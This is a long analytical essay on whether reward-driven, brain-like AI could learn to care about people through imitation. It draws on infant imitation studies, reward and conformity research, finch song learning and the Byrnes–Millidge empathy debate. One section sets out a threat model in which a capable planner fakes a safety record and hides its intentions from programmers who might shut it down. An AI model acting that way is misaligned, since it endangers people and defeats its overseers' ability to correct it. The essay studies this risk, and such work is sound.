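The evidence from babies is less clear. Mothers who imitate their four-month-olds more have babies who mimic faces more, as Heyes's theory predicts, but shared genes that make both mother and child attentive to faces could also explain this. To test the effect of experience, Richmond and colleagues gave parents of four-month-olds a toy book with a mirror in it, or the same book with the mirror covered, and asked them to have the baby play with it for about 20 minutes a day over two weeks. The babies with the mirror then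 showed more activity in the sensorimotor cortex, which handles movement and touch, while watching videos of other babies' faces. But their facial muscles didn't mimic those faces any more than before. The brain result is also uncertain, because 34 of the 52 babies had no usable recording from before the training, and the researchers filled in their group's average. The study supports half of Heyes's theory at most. Experience seems to strengthen the link between seeing an action and doing it, but there is no sign yet that a stronger link makes babies copy more.

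### How babbling connects sounds to movements

It is easier to see how a child could learn the link for speech. A babbling baby sends commands to its mouth and larynx and immediately hears the result. One set of commands closes the lips and gives "ba", and another puts the tongue against the gum behind the upper teeth and gives "da". After many repetitions, the baby knows roughly what each command will sound like. It can then use this knowledge in reverse, so that when a parent says "da", the sound brings up the command that has produced that sound before. Engineers call a mapping from a desired result back to a command an inverse model. Nobody has to show the baby the right command, because the baby generated the commands itself. It also needs no reward for matching anybody, although it must have some reason to babble.

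If this account is right, children who can't hear themselves should have trouble learning to speak. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* reports that deaf infants start to babble later than others. In one pair of twin boys, the one with severe hearing loss had marked difficulty with vowels and consonants, and the gap between the brothers widened with age. But deaf children can't hear other people either, so these findings don't isolate the effect of hearing one's own voice.

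This complicates Byrnes's second premise. A child can learn to translate sounds into motor commands through some months of babbling, and adults evidently have a similar translation for many gestures, whether learned or innate. Since people can turn at least some forecasts into movements, the contrast with a language model has to depend on whether they actually make those movements. In the counter-mirror experiment, seeing a finger move prepared a muscle in the viewer, but people can watch a finger without moving their own. Byrnes thinks that people make the movement when they want to, and that their wants come from reward.

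### What Sutton and Patel disagree about

In a 2025 interview, whose transcript was published as *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, that children begin by imitating, much as language models do. "No, of course not," Sutton replied. He said that he sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes about without anyone showing them how. A baby may want to make the same sound as its mother, but for the movements that would make the sound, "there's no targets for that". Sutton is describing the correspondence problem. In pretraining, the text gives a language model the right next token every time, whereas a baby hears only the right sound from its mother and has to find the movements by trying things out.

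Patel answered that a language model also makes a guess and gets feedback that it was wrong, like a child who mispronounces a word. He called next-token prediction "very short-horizon RL" (reinforcement learning), which would put imitation and RL on a continuum.

In the wallet stories, 90 of 100 finders return the wallet. Suppose a learner guesses "returns" with probability q and earns one point for each correct guess. Its average score is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, which is highest when q is 1, so it learns to guess "returns" every time. A language model trained on the same stories learns to give "returns" a probability of 0.9. Patel can remove the difference by rewarding the learner with the logarithm of the probability it gave the correct word, but that is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. The two methods can therefore have the same objective, but a learner that gets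 only a score isn't told what it should have done, while a language model is given the correct token every time. A baby trying to say "da" is somewhere in between, because it can hear how far off it was but not which movement would have been right.

Sutton claimed more than the correspondence problem supports. He said that psychologists' accounts of learning contain nothing like imitation, except perhaps in extreme cases, and that squirrels learn all about the world without going to school. Squirrels may well do without imitation. Davis and colleagues note that even other apes mostly reproduce the result of an action rather than the particular movements. Human children do copy the movements, and researchers on both sides of the newborn dispute accept this. Oostenbroek and colleagues begin their paper by saying that children copy other people's actions very faithfully.

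Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. To live on seals in the Arctic, a hunter has to make the right bait, find the animal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Patel argued that nobody could reason out all these steps alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders first and make small improvements afterwards. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". By then, the two differed mainly about what is worth explaining. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, while Patel wants to know why people, unlike squirrels, can make semiconductors.

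The infant studies can settle only the part of this dispute that concerns the first months. If newborns were born able to match many gestures, Sutton would be wrong that their movements have no targets. So far the evidence mostly favours him, with tongue protrusion as a possible exception, but a clear positive result from ManyBabies would count against him. The studies don't show how much of an adult's skill comes from copying, because a young seal hunter learned long ago which movements go with what he sees. They also don't show whether AI developers should start from human text. A language model never has to match actions it sees to movements of its own, as a baby does, so it could gain a great deal from imitation even if babies gain nothing from it in their first months.

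## Do people copy others because copying is rewarding?

A child copies only some of the movements it sees, even when it can match them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that the motivation to imitate, conscious or not, "always ultimately arises from RL reward signals".

Evidence is easier to find for two weaker claims. People may copy more when copying benefits them, as when a new employee copies whoever gets promoted. They may also find copying rewarding in itself, even if they gain nothing further. Both claims could be true and Byrnes's "always" still be wrong, because some copying might need no reward at all.

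### Sweets, praise and a Bobo doll

Neal Miller and John Dollard argued in *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941) that people learn to copy the same way rats learn to press levers. In one of their examples, a small boy happens to run after his older brother, who is running to meet their father, and the father gives them both sweets. From then on, the boy runs when his brother runs. In an experiment with boxes, Miller and Dollard found that children learned to copy another child if opening the same box got them sweets, and learned to do the opposite if the sweets were only in the other box.

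A pigeon could learn in this way to peck when other pigeons peck, because it often finds food when it pecks along with them. But *Social learning through associative processes* points out that such a learner has to learn to copy each action separately, so it never gains a general ability to imitate. People clearly have this ability, since they can copy a dance step they have never been rewarded for.

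Donald Baer and James Sherman (1964) tested whether rewarding children for copying some actions would lead them to copy others. Through a talking puppet, an experimenter praised young children for copying the puppet's nods, mouth movements and nonsense phrases. The puppet also pressed a bar, but the children were never praised for copying that. Some copied it anyway, and they pressed less when the praise for the other three actions stopped and more when it resumed. Baer and Sherman proposed that similarity to the puppet had become rewarding in itself because it had so often led to praise. Psychologists call this generalised imitation. It would give Byrnes the link he needs between particular rewards and a general habit of copying, although the children may simply have assumed that the puppet wanted them to copy everything.

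Albert Bandura (1965) separated learning an action from performing it. He showed 66 nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable Bobo doll in unusual ways, such as hitting it with a mallet. In one version, a second adult rewarded the attacker with sweets and praise. In another, the second adult scolded and spanked the attacker, and a third version showed neither reward nor punishment. Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with a similar doll and other toys. Children who had seen the punishment copied the fewest attacks. But when an experimenter offered juice and stickers for every action they could reproduce, the difference between the groups disappeared, showing that they had all learned about the same amount from the film.

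This fits Byrnes's account well. The children learned what the adult did just by watching, and the consequences they expected affected whether they did it too. It is harder to explain why the children who saw no consequences copied as much as those who saw the attacker rewarded. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment of Bandura's with the same puzzle, in which children attacked the doll after watching an adult who got nothing for it. The children had nobody to please at that point. Rigoli suggests that they had adopted the adult's goal of damaging the doll. A simpler possibility is that the adult gave them the idea of hitting an inflatable doll with a mallet, and they found it fun.

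### Copying steps that do nothing

Useless actions make a better test, because they aren't fun and don't help. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) let young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children watch a person get a reward out of a box. The person first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children copied the poke. When it was transparent and they could see the stick hit a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the poke and went straight for the reward, but the children mostly still copied it. Psychologists call this copying of useless actions over-imitation.

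Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) think that children copy unnecessary steps, or over-imitate, because they automatically assume that whatever an adult does to an object on purpose is necessary. The researchers trained children to point out unnecessary steps and then told them to leave such steps out, but the children still copied them. If this explanation is right, a child who over-imitates is planning in the ordinary way to get the prize, but with a false belief about which steps are needed.

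Other psychologists think that children copy in order to belong. Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter (2009) showed five-year-olds short cartoons in which a group of shapes shut another shape out. These children then copied an adult's actions more closely than children who had seen a cartoon without any exclusion. In Rigoli's terms, they were using imitation to obtain a social reward that people want from birth. (Which social rewards are innate is a large question of its own.)

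A third explanation is that children think the useless step is part of the proper way to do the task. Ben Kenward (2012) found that preschool children protested when a puppet left out an unnecessary action that an adult had demonstrated. A child who sees the step as a rule may follow it because breaking rules feels bad, or because adults usually object.

A defender of Byrnes can accept any of these explanations, since getting the prize, having company and avoiding a telling-off are all rewards of some kind. But that means over-imitation is weak evidence for his claim. None of the three experiments measured a reward signal, and it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the reward theory.

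### When another person's choice works like a win

Computational models make more exact predictions. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, had people choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. In their first experiment, the better symbol won a point 70 per cent of the time and lost one otherwise, with the odds reversed for the worse symbol. Between their own turns, participants saw which symbol a partner had chosen but not whether the partner had won. In fact, a computer generated the partner's choices, picking the better symbol 80 per cent of the time for a skilled partner and 20 per cent for an unskilled one.

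Najar and colleagues compared several ways in which a partner's choice might affect the learner. In decision biasing, it temporarily changes the probability that the learner will choose the same symbol:

P(d) ← P(d) + a × [1 − P(d)]

Here d is the symbol that the partner chose, P(d) is the learner's probability of choosing it next, and a is a copying rate. In value shaping, the partner's choice changes Q(d), the learner's lasting estimate of what the symbol is worth:

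Q(d) ← Q(d) + a × [1 − Q(d)]

If a is 0.2 and both symbols start with a value of zero, decision biasing raises the probability of copying from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Value shaping instead raises the value of the symbol being copied from 0 to 0.2. The model turns values into choices with a softmax, much as a language model does with its scores. If the softmax multiplies differences in value by 3, the probability of copying becomes 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or about 0.65.

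| Situation | Decision biasing | Value shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Before any demonstration | 50% | 50% |
| After one demonstration | 60% | 65% |
| After two demonstrations in a row | 60% | 75% |
| Second choice after one demonstration | 50% | 65% |

(The last row leaves out whatever the learner finds out from their own first choice.) Decision biasing and value shaping differ most in how long the effect of a demonstration lasts. Najar and colleagues found that a skilled partner's choice still influenced the learner's second choice, which decision biasing couldn't reproduce. A more elaborate version of decision biasing could add up several demonstrations, but it couldn't reproduce this influence either. Value shaping also did better than a model in which learners worked out the partner's preferences and consulted them separately. It did best again in a third experiment with 302 people, where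 it best described an estimated 53 per cent of them.

Value shaping uses the same formula as learning from one's own results, with a win of one point in place of the result. Seeing a partner choose a symbol therefore affects the learner in the same way as choosing it and winning, but more weakly, because participants gave more weight to their own results. This is why Najar and colleagues call the partner's choice a pseudo-reward.

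There are two problems with taking this as support for Byrnes. Rigoli points out that participants may only have concluded that the symbol paid well. The experimenters had told them that each symbol had the same value for both players, so a partner's choice was useful information about which symbol to pick. Participants could therefore have copied to earn money, without finding copying itself rewarding.

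Najar and colleagues raise the other problem themselves. In a one-step task, giving an action a bonus, raising its estimated value and directly raising its probability all have the same effect. Directly raising an action's probability looks a lot like what pretraining does to a language model, and the experiment can't show whether people do a little of this too.

In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) tested whether people find it rewarding to agree with others. They reasoned that anything present when people receive a reward becomes more attractive to them. If agreeing is rewarding, a colour that people see whenever they agree should become more attractive, just as a colour paired with winning money should.

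In one experiment, 359 people gambled online in groups of three. Each person chose one of two shapes and then saw what both shapes paid and what the other two players had chosen. Both shapes had the same average payoff, so players could not learn anything useful from the others' choices. The background colour depended on whether the player had won and whether the others had agreed. People did conform, since after a loss they were more likely to stay with a shape if both of the others had also chosen it than if neither had.

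In the first study, people came to like the colours that went with winning money but not the colours that went with agreement, contrary to the reward theory. Their choices also fitted a model of plain copying better than one in which agreement was a reward. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that copying is rewarding in itself, but it depends on a rather insensitive test. Even money had only a small effect on how much people liked the colours. In the second study, players preferred winning colours only when the others had disagreed with them, and players who were gambling for charity showed no consistent change in liking, even for colours that went with money. The test could easily have missed a weak reward from agreeing with strangers on a screen.

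### Does the brain treat agreement as a reward?

Brain scans first made the reward theory of conformity popular. According to *The neuroscience of social conformity*, Vasily Klucharev and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate women's faces and then showed them a supposed group average. When the two ratings differed, activity rose in a frontal region that responds to conflict and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which responds when people expect a reward. People with larger changes in activity were more likely to move their ratings towards the group's when they saw the faces again.

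Klucharev and colleagues compared this pattern to a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. Many neurons that release dopamine fire more when a result is better than expected and less when it is worse. On this reading, finding out that everyone else likes a face you dislike is a small disappointment, and you learn from it as you would from losing a bet.

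Later results were less consistent. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits* reports no extra activity in the conflict region when people disagreed with a group. The nucleus accumbens became more active when they agreed, rather than less active when they disagreed. Other studies have found this too, including *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (2010), in which 28 people learned what two music reviewers thought of songs they wanted to buy. A response to agreement still fits the reward theory, though it suggests that people are pleasantly surprised by agreement more than they are disappointed by disagreement.

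The bigger difficulty is inferring pleasure from activity in the striatum, the larger region that contains the nucleus accumbens. Mauter and Liljeholm note that its lower part, which includes the nucleus accumbens, also responds to novelty and to unpleasant events, and that Levorsen and colleagues looked for a signal common to social and ordinary rewards in a 2021 study and didn't find one. Activity there also rises when people imitate simple body movements, which Mauter and Liljeholm take as a sign that the region does more than register reward. Byrnes could equally say that copying the movements was rewarding. The scans can't show which interpretation is right, because nobody changed the signal to see whether the copying changed with it.

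### How a finch learns its father's song

Researchers can do that in songbirds. A young male zebra finch learns its song from an adult, usually its father, in two overlapping stages. It memorises the adult's song, mostly in its first five weeks or so, and then practises for weeks until its own song resembles the one it remembers.

The finch readily copies the song of an adult it lives with, but not a recording it hears passively. In *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour*, Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) traced this preference to midbrain cells that release dopamine into HVC, a region that controls singing. When an adult sang to a young bird, 18 of the 22 midbrain neurons they measured became more active. Recorded songs and adults that weren't singing had no such effect.

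Tanaka and colleagues then manipulated the dopamine signal. They housed young finches with a tutor for an hour and a half on each of five days. When they blocked dopamine receptors in the birds' HVC during these lessons, the birds didn't copy the tutor's song. Blocking the receptors just after the lessons didn't prevent copying. Other birds copied a recorded song when the researchers stimulated dopamine release in HVC while playing it. So in finches, dopamine is necessary for this stage of imitation, and with a recording it can make up for a missing tutor.

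The dopamine may mark the song as worth remembering without acting as a reward, which would feel good or train the bird to repeat an action. In one part of the experiment, none of the birds sang during the lesson or for several hours afterwards, yet their HVC had already begun to respond to the tutor's song. Dopamine helps birds correct their songs in Area X, a singing region in the basal ganglia, but when Tanaka and colleagues blocked it there during lessons, the birds copied normally. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* suggests attention and arousal as the explanation instead, and notes that human infants also learn speech sounds better from a live person than from passive listening.

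The case for reward is much stronger in the practice stage. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes an experiment in which young finches practised alone in soundproof rooms. No other bird could reward them for singing well, so any reward had to be internal.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X while six young finches practised a total of 25 syllables. They compared each attempt with the bird's adult version of the syllable. Dopamine rose when an attempt was closer to the adult version than the last eleven had been, and fell when it was further away. The rise after the best tenth of attempts was statistically significant for 24 of the 25 syllables, and the fall after the worst tenth was significant for all 25.

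This looks like reinforcement learning because the dopamine response depends on how an attempt compares with recent ones. Suppose a bird's recent attempts have scored 50 out of 100 for accuracy. An attempt that scores 60 raises dopamine, but a few weeks later, when the bird usually scores 80, the same score lowers it. A critic in an actor-critic system behaves the same way. The songs also later moved in the direction that had accompanied high dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues say they still have to show cause and effect in young birds. In adult finches, other researchers have already raised the pitch of a syllable by activating dopamine fibres in Area X whenever the bird sang it high.

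Song learning in finches is the best evidence that matching another's behaviour can be rewarding in itself. It also supports Byrnes's contrast with language models, because a finch that has memorised a song still needs weeks of trial and error before it can sing it. But the finch seems to be rewarded only for accuracy, and it doesn't need a further reason to want each syllable. Once it has accepted a tutor, its copying may therefore be about as uncritical as a language model's.

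Copying might be rewarding even without a special instinct for imitation. *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* (Triesch, 2013) proposes that a learner first watches a tutor and builds an efficient internal description of what it sees and hears. When the learner acts, it gets a larger internal reward the better that description fits the results. Acting like the tutor gives the best fit, so the learner gradually becomes more like the tutor. This is a hypothesis, but it shows how a general reward could produce a lot of imitation.

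### The admired skateboarder and the despised one

People copy selectively. Byrnes says you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does. He distinguishes two reasons for imitating. One is to get something you already want, as when you want an apple, see someone take one from a cupboard, and go to the same cupboard. The other is a new desire, as when the popular children at school start skateboarding and you may come to want to do it too. Byrnes attributes this new desire to innate social instincts.

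Some of what looks like admiration could be another example of the apple case. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, explain selective copying by supposing that people work out whose goals resemble their own. If a friend with your taste in food orders a curry, you will probably like it, but a stranger's curry may be far too hot for you. Similarly, if someone who enjoys the things you enjoy likes skateboarding, you have reason to think you would too. This helps explain why people ignore those who are unlike them. It does less to explain why someone would give up skateboarding because a person they despise has taken it up, since skateboarding is still as much fun as before.

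Value shaping can describe this if the copying rate can be negative. With a rate of −0.2, watching someone choose a symbol lowers its value from 0 to −0.2, and the probability of choosing it falls from 50 to 35 per cent. When Najar and colleagues tried this version on their second experiment, it explained the choices of people with an unskilled partner better than a model that ignored the partner, which suggests that some of them were avoiding the partner's choices. They had a practical reason to, because this partner was usually wrong. In the third experiment, people copied the better player more only if they had been told the player's score on an intelligence test, so reputation can matter as well as performance.

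Learners in these experiments adjust how much they copy in ways that tend to earn them more points, which is good evidence that reward influences copying. It doesn't prove that selective copying requires reward, because a language model can also be selective. If a story describes a teenager who loathes the local skateboarders, a good model will predict that he stays off skateboards and will write the story that way, without needing to share his dislike. But the model gets its selectivity from the people it imitates, and people must get theirs from another source.

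Watching others may also change what people find rewarding. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first, the discs didn't improve their performance. The children then saw other children receiving discs, but couldn't see what the others were doing to get them. After that, the discs worked as a reward. Rigoli concludes that the discs hadn't become a means to anything else, and regards the experiment as the best evidence that people can adopt one another's goals as ends in themselves.

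That conclusion seems too strong, because a child who sees others collecting discs might reasonably suspect that the discs are useful. Even so, the experiment complicates the order of events in Byrnes's story, because the children didn't need an existing desire for discs to want what others had. Byrnes would say that a social instinct produced the new desire, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

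### Copying without wanting to

Automatic mimicry is a harder case for him. Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh (1999) had people describe photographs together with a stranger who was secretly working for the experimenters. Participants rubbed their faces more when the stranger kept rubbing theirs, and shook their feet more when the stranger shook a foot. They didn't seem to notice they were doing it.

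Byrnes allows for unconscious motives, and mimicry can bring rewards, since people tend to like those who subtly mimic them. But those rewards may not be what causes the mimicry. If Heyes is right that the sight of an action and the motor command for it become linked because they occur together, then seeing a foot shake could trigger the same movement without reward at any stage. Rigoli describes this as a link between a stimulus and an action, as opposed to behaviour aimed at a goal. The evidence can be explained without an unnoticed reward, though nobody has ruled one out.

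A reader of Byrnes's essay raised a different objection, about object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The reader argued that babies absorb this from a culture in which adults treat objects as permanent, rather than choosing to learn it for some reward. Byrnes doubted that culture has much to do with it, and pointed to a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if hidden objects still existed.

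His position didn't depend on winning that argument, because learning object permanence, such as that a toy is still under the blanket, doesn't involve copying anyone. Object permanence is knowledge about the world, which in his theory brains acquire by prediction, without reward.

The theory could become impossible to refute, however. If every signal that makes an action more likely counts as a reward, all copying depends on reward by definition, and so does pretraining. Researchers haven't settled on a narrower meaning. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 human and animal studies of social reward and found no agreement on what makes a reward social. Scientists also disagree about whether such rewards are innate or whether people learn them because others provide food and shelter.

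Byrnes uses "reward" narrowly, to mean signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem that train a person's choices. Testing his claim properly would require blocking those signals and seeing whether any copying remained, which is possible in finches but not in children. For now, the claim that people usually copy because copying is rewarding is easier to defend than the claim that they always do. The most likely exceptions are small movements such as face-rubbing, which a person can copy from a stranger without adopting any of the stranger's concern for other people.

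## Does watching people teach a reward-driven learner to care about them?

Byrnes's third premise is that a reward-driven machine can't learn to care about people by watching them, even though children spend years watching people help and comfort one another and most grow up to care about others. He thinks that watching people shows a learner what they do and what happens next, but gives it no new reason to do anything.

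### The man in the ice-cream queue

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes imagines an onlooker who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. The onlooker learns that Ahmed gets an ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds him being there, and also learns something about what Ahmed wants and believes. An onlooker who likes ice cream now knows how to get one and may join the queue, while one who doesn't like it has learned just as much but has no reason to join.

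Suppose an onlooker concludes that queuing leads to ice cream 95 per cent of the time, and that waiting reduces reward by 2 points. If ice cream is worth 8 points to them, queuing is worth 0.95 × 8 − 2 = 5.6 points. If ice cream is worth nothing to them, queuing is worth −2 points. More watching can raise the onlooker's estimate from 95 to 100 per cent, but an onlooker who gets no reward from ice cream still won't queue.

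*Foom & Doom 2* compares Ahmed to a waterfall. Seeing water go over a cliff doesn't make anyone want to jump after it. Ahmed provides much more useful information than the water, but Byrnes thinks a learner without social drives would treat both as facts about the world.

Most people see more in the queue than that. They may feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or decide that only losers queue there. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives. He thinks we are so used to them that we mistake them for a normal part of seeing and understanding.

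The distinction between facts and motives can't by itself settle whether a brain-like learner would come to care about the people it watches. "Ahmed is queuing" doesn't logically imply "I should queue", but a learning algorithm doesn't need that inference. Pretraining turns records of what people did into behaviour without it. The answer depends on whether anything in a brain-like learner turns what it sees into something it wants.

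### Two ways to learn from chess players

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. If its developers had instead hired thousands of people to play against it, with the same reward function, it would have observed an enormous amount of human behaviour, and learning how people think would have helped it win.

Suppose the program can choose between a solid move, which wins 60 per cent of the time, and a trap, which wins 95 per cent of the time if the opponent misses it but only 40 per cent if the opponent sees it. The trap wins more often overall whenever the chance of a miss is above 0.20/0.55, or about 36 per cent. Knowing its opponents better helps the program tell when to set the trap, but nothing in this training would make it play like them or care if they were miserable afterwards.

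McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson (2020) built Maia, a chess program that does play like people. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they adapted AlphaZero's network to predict the moves in recorded human games, and Maia can predict the moves of players at a particular skill level. They also trained a network to predict when a player was about to blunder. When Maia predicts a blunder, it plays that blunder, whereas the imaginary AlphaZero would use the same prediction to win.

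The comparison shows that a learner can know people well without becoming like them. But AlphaZero has only one, unusually narrow reward, so the comparison can't show that a learner with many rewards, living among people it depends on, would be equally indifferent to them.

### From indifference to ruthlessness

Byrnes expects an indifferent agent to be dangerous, though indifference alone might do no harm. His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* starts with what the AI can do. An AI that can found a company and run it for years can't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes thinks that in practice it could find the ones that work in only two ways, by imitating people who know how to do such things or by searching for actions that bring about what it wants.

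Suppose a planner is trying to win a building contract. It rates an honest bid at 70 points and a bid with a faked safety record at 80. If its goals give no weight to the danger to the people in the building, it will fake the record, even if it wishes them no harm. A penalty of 15 points for the risk of getting caught would make it choose the honest bid, but only until it found a way to cheat with less risk. A penalty of more than 10 points for the danger itself would make it prefer the honest bid even when it was sure to get away with the fake.

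This is why Byrnes rejects the idea that an agent that benefits from cooperating 95 per cent of the time will also cooperate in the remaining 5 per cent. A good planner notices when cooperating doesn't benefit it, whereas a poor planner might not check, and might do better by following a simple rule of being honest. Such rules may partly explain human decency, but a more capable planner needs them less.

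The same reasoning applies to people who might switch the agent off. Byrnes compares them to a cafeteria that might be closed. Someone who expects a closure packs a lunch, and a planner that expects its programmers to interfere will also prepare, perhaps by hiding its intentions.

The argument doesn't apply to all planners equally. Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. He also thinks a planner can care about more than final results. For example, a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend may be very ingenious about it without looking for loopholes. The danger comes from powerful planners that have ambitious goals but no desire of this kind.

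Byrnes gives the example of Europeans who arrived in the Americas. They could have profited by trading with the people who lived there, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking their property. He contrasts this with working people, who could also rob their retired parents but would rather have them around. The colonial example supports his point about incentives, but the colonists presumably had ordinary human social drives, so it also shows that such drives may do little to protect outsiders.

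### Could empathy come free with learning?

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning who shares much of Byrnes's view of the brain, offers the strongest challenge to Byrnes's third premise. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he argues that a learner with purely selfish rewards could come to care about others by accident.

Millidge's "learnt reward model" does much the same job as a value function, and the brain has to apply it to situations it has never experienced. The model evaluates the brain's internal descriptions of situations, and good descriptions of pain share a lot whoever is in pain. When you see a friend burn a hand, your brain's description resembles the one it formed when you burned your own, so the reward model rates the event as bad. Millidge thinks that completely separating your own experiences from other people's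 would require two versions of every concept and at least twice as much data to learn them.

This theory predicts that empathy comes in degrees and is stronger towards those who resemble us. Millidge reports that people do empathise more with members of their own group, and with species more closely related to ours. It also predicts that empathy is widespread among mammals. Rats become more sensitive to pain when they see another rat receive electric shocks, and they will refuse to pull a lever that gives them food if it also shocks another rat.

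Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a child who likes tofu may have good feelings about feta at first sight, because the two look similar, but only until the first bite. Adults easily hold separate opinions of the two foods. Byrnes thinks "me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" are just as easy to tell apart, because only the first fills your own stomach.

A small model can show how the correction works. Suppose a learner gets 10 points of reward for eating chocolate. It estimates reward by adding two numbers, one for anybody eating chocolate and one for the eater being itself. If it has learned only from its own meals, and both numbers started at zero and rose together, each is now 5. The learner therefore estimates that seeing somebody else eat chocolate is worth 5 points, which is Millidge's accidental empathy. Now let the learner alternate between watching another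 person eat chocolate, which brings it no reward, and eating some itself. Each time, it changes the numbers it used by a fifth of its error.

| Rounds of watching and eating | Value of eating chocolate | Value of seeing another eat it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 10.0 | less than 0.1 |

The learner can do this with one concept of chocolate by adding the fact of who is eating. Byrnes accepts that thoughts about oneself and others use many of the same neurons, and that people understand others partly by simulating them. He claims that the shared motive fades even though the shared concept remains.

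When Byrnes put the chocolate case to Millidge, he added that adults do have empathy, so something must prevent the correction. He favored the theory that the brain can detect when a feeling comes from thinking about someone else, and then withholds the error signal. Millidge answered that people do lose some empathy with age and experience. For the empathy that lasts, he suggested that the brain might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supply a real reward or punishment. Byrnes would count that check as an evolved mechanism, so they agreed on much. Empathy may start from the overlap, but something else has to preserve it.

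The evidence about rats seems to support this compromise. A commenter on Millidge's essay pointed out that flinching at another's pain does a rat little harm, so it might survive by accident, but giving up food is a real loss, and further learning ought to stop it. If rats keep giving up food, something is probably maintaining the motive. That motive may not be concern for the other rat, though, since a rat's cries of pain could also signal danger.

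Some of the correction might also fail because other people's well-being really predicts one's own. If somebody else's chocolate usually meant a share for the learner worth 2 points, the value in the last column would settle at 2 instead of zero. A reader of Byrnes's reply suggested that young animals that depend on their group may learn to value its welfare for this reason. Byrnes objected that such values should disappear when circumstances change. As a child he was not allowed to drive, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. By the same reasoning, a child who cared about their parents only because they needed them would stop caring after leaving home.

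Byrnes seems to have the stronger argument about what a selfish reward can support over a lifetime. His claim that the effect wouldn't last "five minutes" is less certain, because how quickly it fades depends on how often the learner gets corrected and how broadly it generalises. Millidge doesn't claim that the effect would make AI safe, and agrees that strong optimisation would probably erase it. An AI running in a data centre also lacks a body like ours, so its descriptions of its own states might have little in common with its descriptions of human pain.

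### Taking over other people's goals

Rigoli proposes another way for observation to create motives. In imitative incentive learning, a person sees somebody pursue something, works out their goal, and comes to value it as an end in itself. An onlooker with no interest in ice cream might start to want some because Ahmed does. That would contradict Byrnes's account of the queue.

Byrnes and Rigoli use the term "reward function" differently. For Byrnes, it is the innate rule that produces rewards. Rigoli also includes things a person has learned to value for their own sake, which Byrnes calls desires. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes says that a desire forms when a concept is active just before a reward, and that it persists only if it still reflects a real pattern in the reward function.

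Learned goals can at least outlast the reason for them. Rigoli describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005) in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water unappealing by teaching the rats to associate it with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever just to see the cue. If other people's smiles often come before something good, a child might come to value smiles for their own sake. Such learned values usually stop motivating behaviour when the reward no longer follows, as Byrnes would expect. But Rigoli notes that people mostly keep the ethical values they acquire when young, though the rewards that first taught those values may also continue.

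Evidence that people adopt ends merely by watching is much thinner. The children who began to work for plastic discs after seeing other children receive them are still Rigoli's best case. Another experiment fits Byrnes better. Aarts and colleagues (2004) had people read about someone trying to earn money. Readers who already cared about money then pursued it more, but the others didn't, much like onlookers who do and don't like ice cream. (A later meta-analysis found the evidence for this effect inconclusive.)

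Imitative incentive learning may require a social drive, though not a wish for approval or company, which is the explanation Rigoli wants to improve on. Rigoli suggests that people may be predisposed to adopt one another's goals, and that this evolved because sharing goals makes it easier to cooperate. Such a predisposition is innate and concerns other people, so it is close to what Byrnes means by a social instinct. AlphaZero has nothing like it, and neither would a brain-like AI unless its designers built it in. Rigoli's theory therefore challenges Byrnes's claim that observation yields only facts, but it doesn't challenge his claim that concern for others needs something innate.

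Adopting someone's goal is also different from caring about that person. If Ahmed wants ice cream and the learner comes to want some too, they become rivals for the last cone. A commenter on Millidge's essay made a similar point about chocolate. To learn concern this way, the learner would have to see someone pursue another person's welfare, for instance by giving up a place in the queue to an old woman, and then adopt the woman's comfort as a goal. The same process could make the learner kinder or crueller, depending on whom it watches.

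In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose give a more general reason for optimism. They point out that human reward circuits reliably produce empathy for friends and love for children, even though the genome can specify only fairly simple rewards. They think simple rewards and rich experience can together be enough to produce human values.

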